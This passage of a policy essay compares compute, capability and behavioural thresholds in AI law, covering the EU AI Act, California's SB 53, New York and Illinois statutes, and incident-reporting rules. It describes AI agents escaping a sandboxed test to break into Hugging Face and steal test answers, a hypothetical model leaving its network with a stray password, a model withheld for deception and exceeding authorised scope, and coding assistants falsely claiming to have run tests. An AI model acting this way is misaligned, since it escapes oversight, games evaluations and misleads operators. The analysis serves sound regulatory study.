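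The argument about commercial pressure applies Schauer's worry about official discretion to companies. A manager who must decide a week before a launch whether a test result is alarming knows what a delay would cost. If the company wrote down a year earlier which results would count as alarming, she has less room to explain the result away, and her colleagues can see if she tries. The company can still rewrite its policy, but then it has to explain the change.

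A fixed threshold is harder to bargain away only after it becomes law, because companies can also bargain over it while legislators are drafting it. *Legal Considerations* recounts that, after critics argued that California's SB 1047 would stifle innovation, legislators removed its test of expected performance and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The deleted test would have widened the bill's coverage as algorithms improved, while the cost requirement would have narrowed it as compute became cheaper.

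### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act contains the most elaborate legal version of a capability threshold. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", so a model must first count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as forecasting weather or transcribing speech, however much compute they use.

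Article 51 places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model also belongs there if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

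The Act's drafters expected that figure to change. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the threshold as initial, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. In the consolidated text of July 2026 it was still 10²⁵. The recital also calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. The count includes the computation developers use to generate synthetic data (training material that a model produces) and to fine-tune the model, as well as the main training run.

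Alder's developer would have to act early, because its total compute is far above the threshold and, under the guidelines, a company should estimate its compute before the main training run. Article 52 gives the company at most two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. The notification has to include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to make it. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting compute throughout the model's life, in case later training takes the model above it.

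A company can try to rebut the presumption. Suppose a second developer trains a model called Birch with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Birch performs much worse than the leading models. The developer can send the Commission benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, to show that Birch lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, which would help Birch's case more than Alder's.

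The systemic-risk duties apply to Birch while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when the developer receives the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. If it rejects them, the classification stands from the moment the model first met the condition.

The Commission does not accept good safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. A company with excellent filters against questions about weapons still has to assess whether they work and whether users can get round them. It can then use those filters to show that it is meeting its duties. Under a capability threshold, the model's ability determines whether the developer has duties, and its safeguards help determine whether the developer has met them. If safeguards could exempt a model, the regulator might stop checking them when they mattered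 most.

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that is below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, for example text or biological sequences
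- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how independently the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

Two of the criteria concern popularity, so the category does not depend only on capability. None of the criteria covers misconduct or past harm. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons.

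Developers of models in the systemic-risk class must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, order corrective measures and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

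Under the Act, developers can predict whether a model will enter the class much more easily than whether it can leave. Birch's developer can calculate whether it must notify the Commission. But under the guidelines, an exemption depends on how the model compares with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and that level rises as rivals improve. A company planning a training run therefore cannot know exactly how capable its model can be and still have a chance of an exemption.

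### American definitions

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office. The order's broad definition covered large, general models that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. As in the EU, a model that met the definition was covered even if it had safeguards. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical criteria, reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

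American states kept the compute threshold but dropped the broad definition. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law defines a frontier model as one that is general in its output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and other material changes count towards the total. If a company took a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and trained it further with 2 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, enough to make it a frontier model.

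According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the original version of New York's RAISE Act required a training cost of at least $100 million and also covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a stronger model. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. A small model that learned most of its skills from Alder would now probably fall outside the New York law, although the legislature originally meant to include such models.

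The Illinois law, SB 315, uses the same definition. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit duty begins a year after the rest of the law. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would also adopt California's definition.

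| Law | Compute threshold | Other ways in or out |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | A broad definition based on dangerous abilities, for the Commerce Department to make precise |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | Developers can rebut it; the Commission can designate models below it |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ FLOP | The model must also be general and adaptable |

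In the European Commission's guidelines, the general-purpose category starts at 10²³ FLOP, and the presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* presents 10²⁵ as the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk but below the threshold in all three states.

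The states' version is easier to apply than the EU's but harder to correct. An early draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed that power and instead required a state department to recommend changes to the legislature each year. In comments on California's policy, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) supported compute thresholds as the best available option. It also argued that every threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should make them quick and easy to update.

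### From a test result to a safeguard

Companies usually define their thresholds by dangerous abilities. Toh and Jain note that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all contain capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and release controls. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how the Forum's members generally use test results to make decisions.

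To set a capability threshold, a company starts with a threat scenario. Its staff and outside experts might work out how a small group with basic scientific training could make and release a biological weapon, and at which steps most such groups would fail. They then write a capability statement, which describes the help from a model that would be intolerable without safeguards. The Forum's example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company writes the statement before it tests the model, so that the results cannot influence what it counts as dangerous.

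The least demanding test compares the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks, the company can usually stop there. Testers first have to check that a low score reflects a lack of ability, because a model may refuse the questions or deliberately do badly. A careful company also leaves a safety margin by running fuller tests when a model comes close to the level of concern, since benchmarks are imprecise and users may find ways to get more out of the model than the testers did.

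Suppose Alder scores higher than its predecessor, so the testers cannot clear it by comparison. They next examine what the Forum calls bottlenecks, the skills without which an attack would fail. Experts had expected most novices to fail at the laboratory work, but with Alder's help the novices manage it. The company then recruits 80 more novices for a harmless simulation of the main steps in making a weapon and gives half of them access to Alder. Of the 40 without Alder, 4 succeed (10%), compared with 14 of the 40 with it (35%).

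If the company had decided beforehand that a rise of 15 percentage points was intolerable, its best estimate of 25 exceeds that limit. Some frameworks then require a listed set of safeguards. Others require the company to reassess the risk with safeguards in place before it decides on release. The company might add filters that block help with weapons, monitor users for suspicious requests and protect the weights better against theft. It could then repeat the simulation with the filters on. If 5 of 40 novices now succeeded, the rise would be only 2.5 points. That would support releasing Alder on the company's own servers, but not publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the filters.

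The decision would be harder if only 8 of the 40 novices with Alder had succeeded. The rise would then be 10 points, below the line. But chance has a large effect in groups this small, and the usual 95% confidence interval would run from slightly below zero to about 25 points. The company would not have shown that Alder is either dangerous or safe.

Under a precautionary threshold, developers apply safeguards unless they can rule out the dangerous ability. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. The Forum also describes developers adding precautionary safeguards once a model removes the known bottlenecks, without waiting for a full simulation. Alder's developer would need about 385 people in each group to rule out a 15-point rise at the example's success rates, and adding the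 safeguards might well be cheaper than running that study.

Like the EU's presumption, the precautionary version puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a company with poor tests cannot benefit from its own ignorance. But as models become more capable, developers may be unable to rule out dangerous abilities in any of them. The threshold would then apply to every new model and would not indicate which ones deserve the most attention.

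### Capable models that do no harm

Critics object that capability thresholds burden many developers whose models will never hurt anyone. Most people who use a highly capable model want help with code, letters or homework, and a model that could assist an attack may never be asked to. Maldonado describes the risk plans, audits and reports required of developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk as a "compliance tax". To reduce this burden, she proposes a better capability threshold, with a federal body defining frontier models by the abilities relevant to catastrophic harm and regularly updating the definition.

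Defenders of thresholds reply that crossing one should lead to scrutiny rather than prohibition. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes a compute threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination. A filter can be worthwhile even if most of the models it selects are harmless. Suppose that twenty models cross the threshold, that examining each costs $2 million, and that two of them could each contribute to a disaster costing $1 billion. The examinations cost $40 million in total and pay for themselves if they lower the chance of disaster by two percentage points for each of the two dangerous models. A ban would also stop those two, but it would block eighteen useful models as well.

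Current American state laws are consistent with this reply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that the RAISE Act requires every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model before deploying it. Large developers must also publish a yearly account of how they manage catastrophic risk. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which companies must disclose risks but the state does not judge whether an investment is good.

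The reply becomes weaker as the consequences become more severe. An unnecessary report harms a company far less than an unnecessary ban, so a crude threshold that is good enough for reporting would be a poor basis for the prison sentences in the bill by Sanders and Casar. The reply also doesn't address what officials should do after the examination. Every model above a capability line has, or may have, the ability in question, so officials cannot use the line to choose between those models. They need evidence about how each model behaves, who uses it and whether its developer's safeguards work.

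## The case for judging systems by what they do

Some lawyers and policy writers would start with evidence of how a system behaves. They argue that harm comes from what the system does in a particular setting, so officials learn little from its abilities alone.

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue that a small model in a sensitive job can do more damage than a huge one that never leaves a research laboratory. They compare this to an inexperienced teenager driving a small Fiat down a narrow street at 90 mph, which is much more dangerous than an experienced driver taking a big, powerful Ford pickup truck down the same street at 10 mph. Bias, invented facts and disinformation all occur in models far below the compute thresholds.

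The same ability can also serve good or bad ends, so a limit on Alder's skill at finding software flaws would have deprived the hospital of a possible defence. A behavioural trigger would not apply to a powerful model as long as it behaved well, which gives developers a reason to improve their models' conduct. Under the EU's capability threshold, by contrast, even excellent safeguards do not remove a model from the systemic-risk class.

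Courts also have long experience of judging conduct, such as whether somebody deceived a customer or entered a place without permission, but none of deciding whether a machine is generally intelligent. California's SB 53 draws on this experience. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. This approach is imperfect because many crimes depend on intent, and courts have no settled way to establish what an AI system intended.

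The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks, since traffic law also takes account of the vehicle. Many countries require a special licence for heavy lorries because of the damage they could do. Society can also wait to see how people drive before punishing them, because even a terrible crash kills a limited number of people. Frazier and Reddie still give compute a secondary role, as a reason to look more closely at a model's data and intended use. They mainly propose that developers disclose what they trained a model on, so that a rating body can judge which jobs suit it. That would give officials information about how a company built a model rather than how the model behaves.

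### Model behaviour, developer conduct and use

People who want to regulate "behaviour" may mean what a model does, what its developer does, or what somebody else does with the model. In Alder's case, the model left its test network, its developer had left a working password within reach, and a gang used the model to attack a hospital. The gang could have attacked the hospital even if the developer had stored its passwords better, and prosecuting the gang would not make the developer more careful.

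Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, distinguishes several approaches to regulating AI in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. Governments can regulate models, for example by requiring approval for the most advanced ones. They can regulate uses, with separate rules for AI in classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. Or they can regulate conduct, by applying the laws against fraud, theft and murder whatever tool the offender used. Ball favours the last approach and would update those laws when AI makes new crimes possible.

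Ball illustrates the problem with regulating uses by pointing to OpenAI's 2024 launch of GPT-4o, where a researcher had the model look at him through a phone camera and guess his mood. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A teacher may lawfully look at a pupil's face and conclude that he is upset, so Ball sees no obvious reason to forbid ChatGPT from doing the same. A rule about uses can prohibit a tool somewhere even when nobody misuses it, and regulators have to anticipate AI's thousands of uses.

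A defender of the EU's rule could answer that scale matters. A manager notices the moods of a few employees a day, while a camera system could score every employee's mood every minute, and laws written with human observers in mind may not cover that.

Ball had presented his argument as a correction to Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher who supports compute thresholds. Hammond replied under the post that he also preferred rules about conduct to rules about uses, but that this had no bearing on using compute to identify the laboratories that need oversight. Hammond is right, since a court can use a law against fraud to punish a fraudster, while an agency still needs some other way to decide which companies to inspect before any fraud takes place.

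Each proposal therefore needs a label saying whom or what it targets. The EU's emotion rule targets use, as do Frazier and Reddie, mostly. Ball targets the conduct of anyone who breaks the law, with or without AI. SB 53 mainly targets developers, who must publish safety frameworks and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. AI companies' release tests target the model. Even when a model's behaviour triggers a duty, that duty has to fall on a person or a company, because a court cannot fine a model.

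### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Legislators outside the United States and China have mostly chosen to regulate use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills from places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom. It found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, of which 90 ban a use, 24 ban a capability, and 13 ban a harmful result whatever the cause.

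About half of the prohibitions on uses (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities (roughly 5). About half of the prohibitions on uses include a way to detect a breach, compared with two fifths of those on capabilities.

Prohibitions seem to target conduct mainly because governments already had laws about it. They are most common where they could be added to existing criminal law or online-safety regulation and enforced by existing police or regulators. To enforce a ban on a capability, officials need a test and a pass mark, and none of the 127 prohibitions depends on a capability threshold.

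This comparison exaggerates the advantage of targeting conduct. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, which relies heavily on ethics principles and guidance, so their weakness may reflect who wrote them more than what they target. Enforcement is also weak overall. According to Schwab and colleagues, 56% of all the prohibitions specify no way to detect a breach, and only 14% of the rest identify a monitor other than the regulated company or body. That leaves about eight of the 127 prohibitions with an identified outside monitor.

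Schwab and colleagues also point out a drawback of targeting use. Officials can test a capability before release, but they can enforce a prohibition on a use only after somebody has misused the system. Existing prohibitions mostly cover familiar harms such as manipulation, threats to children and abuses of human rights. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks, although the study excluded defence and national-security law, where some may exist. Governments have found it easiest to prohibit conduct similar to what they had already prohibited, and the most severe dangers from AI have few precedents.

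### What counts as an incident

A duty to report incidents lets officials learn from behaviour that nobody predicted. What they hear about depends on how the law defines an incident.

Commentators often associate SB 53 with disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), those figures belong to the definition of "catastrophic risk". The duty to report applies to "critical safety incidents", which the law defines separately as any of the following:

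- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

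Only the first of these requires harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Theft of the weights or loss of control counts if it injures even one person, and deception can count without any injury. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the law's penalty clause does not mention them.

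SB 53 has a second, slightly different definition for protecting whistleblowers, under which stolen weights also count if they lead to property damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) use this definition when they criticise the law in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. The duty to report uses a narrower definition. If thieves copied Alder's weights and used them to steal $100 million without injuring anyone, the theft of the weights would not be reportable under that clause.

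Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results. An incident qualifies if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Schwab and colleagues note that developers of models with systemic risk must report incidents "without undue delay" but have no fixed deadline, while a separate article sets deadlines for high-risk systems.

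These definitions would treat Alder differently. Suppose a patient had died because the hospital cancelled her operation. The death could count as a serious incident in the EU, since Alder would have contributed to it indirectly. In California it would probably not be reportable, because the gang was a customer using Alder, nobody had stolen the weights or lost control of the model, and one death is far below 50. But if Alder had tricked its developer into switching off a monitor, California could require a report at once, while the EU's definition would generally require harm first.

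The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology failures in the financial sector, relies more on measurement. As Gomez and colleagues describe, its criteria include disruption that affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts longer than 24 hours, reaches two or more member states or costs more than €100,000. Firms must also combine related incidents that share a root cause. If the same fault in a bank's AI assistant locked out 30,000 clients on each of five occasions, the bank would count 150,000 clients and exceed the threshold. The duty falls on the bank, though, even if the fault lay in a model it had bought.

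| | SB 53 | AI Act, Article 3(49) | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers of systemic-risk models and providers of high-risk systems | Financial firms |
| What can count without mass casualties | Deception that raises catastrophic risk, or one injury after loss of control or interference with the weights | One death or serious harm to one person's health | Disruption above set limits for clients, duration, countries or cost |
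| Need for harm | None for deception | Required, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | Disruption or financial loss is enough |
| Related small incidents | No rule for combining them | No working rule for combining them | Firms combine those with the same root cause |

All of these laws have thresholds. DORA's are mostly numerical, while the AI Act relies on words such as "serious", which a developer may find hard to apply to its own data. SB 53 uses both kinds, and its reporting duty applies only to models above a compute threshold.

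Some harms do not come as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would cross a reporting threshold, and a duty to report whenever such signs existed would always apply. Gomez and colleagues propose copying financial firms, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company would report an abnormal rise in the rate or severity of such conversations, once regulators had agreed how to classify them. The method's weakness is that it treats the starting level as normal, even if that level is already too high.

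### A break-in that may not have been reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well agents built on two of its models could exploit software flaws. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was public, and the other was more powerful and unreleased. Staff had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to steal the test's answers.

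Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare this event with the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois now share. No one was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the clause on deception could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have used every available means to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, though not the hacking of a real company. It is also hard to show that a break-in with limited losses "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the event, though it disclosed it voluntarily.

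They object that the duty applies only once a developer knows that a model practised deception and that the danger has grown, which is what officials need the reports to find out. They would rather require developers to report any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or exposes a security failure, even if nobody is harmed.

Legislators have drafted broader definitions. An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, covered events in which a model autonomously did something other than what a user had requested, or technical controls critically failed, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from June, would require reports when a model tries to evade oversight, resist shutdown, deceive its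 operators or obtain unauthorised access to systems. It would exclude behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, unless the model is in production use or the behaviour indicates similar conduct in production. Alder's escape would very probably be reportable under this bill, because Alder used a password without permission during an ordinary repair job.

The bill could also produce a huge number of reports. Coding assistants sometimes claim to have run a test they never ran, which is arguably an attempt to deceive an operator. If a popular assistant did this once in 10,000 tasks and handled ten million tasks a day, its developer would have to report 1,000 cases a day. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine reports and file them periodically, with urgent deadlines only for the most severe cases. They still want reports to be much more detailed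 than the short summaries state laws now require.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) defines an incident more flexibly. Before release, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why its system is acceptably safe. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. If Alder's developer had claimed that the model could not leave a closed network, the escape would be an incident even though it did no damage. A company could limit what counts as an incident by claiming very little, so officials would also need the power to reject a weak case.

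All of these duties depend on the developer noticing the event and admitting it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this matters most for models that companies use only internally. Such models often have fewer safeguards and more access to sensitive systems than public ones, but no customers, journalists or outside researchers can notice when something goes wrong. A regulator may not know that the model exists.

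Someone also needs the power to act on a report. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it. Schwab and colleagues counted eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, and of these bodies only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests models that companies choose to submit but cannot compel a company to change them.

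### Testing behaviour before release

Propensity tests can set off a behavioural trigger before an incident happens in the outside world. Developers might ask a model to fix a program but forbid it to change a certain file, when changing that file would be the easiest solution. They then repeat the task many times, count how often the model breaks the restriction, and check whether it honestly reports what it did.

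Suppose Alder breaks the restriction in 30 of 1,000 attempts, while the previous model did so in 8. If customers gave Alder a million similar jobs a day and it behaved as it did in the tests, it would break restrictions 30,000 times a day, compared with 8,000 for the previous model. The developer has to decide beforehand what rate it will accept, and that should depend on the setting. A rate that is tolerable for a coding assistant on a closed network could be far too high for one that can alter hospital records. How well the tests predict a model's behaviour in real use is a separate problem.

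OpenAI runs many tests of this kind. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model from September, lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about its coding work and behaves well in realistic workplaces. Another test checks whether it declines to exploit a honeypot, a deliberate temptation, while working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the July break-in. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company also introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so a model has to pass a check of its behaviour before staff can use it, as well as before customers can.

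The next model in the series failed to meet OpenAI's standard. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without asking for further instructions.

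Kanchwala (2026) writes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two of the tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported its actions. These failings are worse together, because a user who receives an accurate report can at least undo an unauthorised action.

The requirement that GPT-6.1 Astra failed was therefore about its conduct. A capability threshold would probably have put it in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, and would have given OpenAI no reason to release one and hold back the other. The tests did distinguish between them, before any customer had used the new model. That weakens the common objection that judging AI by its behaviour means waiting for somebody to get hurt.

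On 17 November, seven weeks after the decision, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the successor models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and includes an evaluation called "Blocker Deception". The company released both models that month. A failed behavioural test had kept one version off the market without stopping the development of better ones, which is roughly what defenders of behavioural triggers would hope for.

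No law required OpenAI to hold the model back. The company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A competitor with the same results could have reached the opposite decision, and so could OpenAI if it had needed the revenue more.

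SB 53 could give such a standard some legal force. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so if a developer promised in its framework to hold back any model that failed certain tests, California could penalise it for releasing one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it applies to. The developer could also weaken the promise before releasing the model, provided it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

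## The case for combining triggers or regulating the developer

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra rested on tests that take specialists, computers and time. No regulator could run them on every model, so a law that relies on behaviour still needs a way to choose which models to test. One solution is to use several triggers, in order of how much work they take. Officials would use training compute to choose which models to examine, capability tests to decide how closely to examine each one, and observed behaviour to decide what the developer has to do. A more radical solution is to stop classifying models and place the duties on the companies that make them.

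### Alder's path through three triggers

Suppose a law uses the triggers in that order. Alder was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the law's threshold of 10²⁶, so its developer has to notify the regulator and admit testers when training ends. Crossing the threshold has no other consequence. The developer of a video generator trained with the same compute has the same duties, although the generator could not help anyone attack a hospital.

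The testers find that Alder can discover and exploit unknown flaws in software. Its developer now has to guard the weights, restrict who can use the model, and test how it behaves when free to choose. The compute threshold had included the video generator unnecessarily, and the capability tests correct this. They show no dangerous ability, so the video generator's developer has nothing more to do until it changes the model substantially.

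Capability thresholds cannot distinguish Alder from an equally skilled model that obeys its instructions, but the internal trial can. After Alder uses the stray password to leave its network, the regulator could forbid its release until the developer has found the cause and repeated the trial many times without an escape. A model with the same skills that stayed inside the network every time could go on sale with monitoring.

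Observed behaviour can also show that a capability test underestimated a model. If customers began breaking into computers with a model that testers had cleared, incident reports could trigger fuller testing. That works only if the duty to report covers every model above the compute line, including the cleared ones.

If a dangerous model falls below the compute line, no later step catches it. Cedar, a small model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, mostly on programs that exploit software flaws, would never reach the testers. Suppose ten dangerous models appear in a year, eight of them above the line, and the testers recognise seven of the eight. The system misses three dangerous models. Perfect tests would reduce that to two, because the two below the line are never tested.

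Lawmakers could lower the threshold, since crossing it only triggers an examination. Suppose a threshold of 10²⁶ catches 20 models a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ catches 80, and a full examination costs $2 million. Lowering the threshold would raise the annual cost from $40 million to $160 million. If a quick set of benchmarks costing $50,000 per model cleared 50 of the 80, the total would fall to $64 million, though Cedar would still be below the threshold.

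To catch specialised models, the law needs other triggers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions the possibility of one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers, with any one of them being enough. President Biden's executive order set a lower compute threshold for biology, and the European Commission can designate models that fall below the EU's presumption threshold.

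A regulator could also accept incident reports from anyone about any model. Bommasani and colleagues point out that reporting burdens developers only when an incident happens. But they also cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. Reports about Cedar would arrive only after somebody had used it, which may be too late if its weights are already public.

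### A line that moves with the frontier

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to state what a policy should achieve before they choose its threshold. By that reasoning, one law may need several thresholds. Publishing a short report takes little work, so that duty could cover many developers, while an intrusive audit should probably cover few. A duty to report harm might depend on the number of users, because even a mediocre model can hurt many people if it has 200 million users.

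Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Brundage and colleagues avoid this in their proposal for independent audits by defining frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. Suppose the best system scores 80 today and the best a year ago scored 50. Every system that scores at least 50 is now at the frontier, and in a year's time the threshold will be 80. Legislators don't have to amend the definition, and a capable system stays in the category even if a new method makes it cheaper to train.

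Brundage and colleagues chose capability because it is more directly related to risk than compute or spending is, and because people understand the newest abilities least. They would start frontier developers on basic audits and soon move those closest to the state of the art to deeper ones, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. New releases and serious incidents would prompt further reviews between the regular ones.

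The moving line makes the law less certain for developers, though the one-year lag helps. The scores that will set the line for the next twelve months already exist, so a company can know the line before it finishes training. But it cannot know its own system's score that early, and it may dispute which benchmarks belong in the set. If a rival company is keeping the best system secret, outsiders cannot know the line. The Frontier Model Forum's similar definition avoids that problem by comparing a new model only with models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

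The size of the category also depends on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown would leave very few systems in it. If the best score had risen only from 78 to 80 in the past year, a system scoring 75 would be outside the category despite being nearly as capable as the leader.

When progress is fast, systems leave the category without becoming safer. The system that scores 60 today will be exempt next year, when the line is 80, even though its abilities will be the same. That is reasonable if people have used the year to prepare defences against those abilities, but under this definition the system becomes exempt whether or not they have.

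Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that cruder proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why laws tend to use compute, revenue or spending. They suggest that regulators with enough technical knowledge could grant quick exemptions to reduce the errors that any threshold produces. A moving definition seems better suited to choosing whom to audit than to a criminal prohibition, where people need to know exactly what is illegal.

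### Regulating the company

Dean Ball argued in 2024 for relying on laws about conduct. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale University propose that the law cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company operates. A developer might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal body that existed to prevent such failures. Duties that cover only how the company handles Alder would not address these risks.

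Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that owns a highly skilled agent with no secret knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable on its own, but the agent could use the other model's knowledge. Hundreds of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model, even if none crosses a compute threshold.

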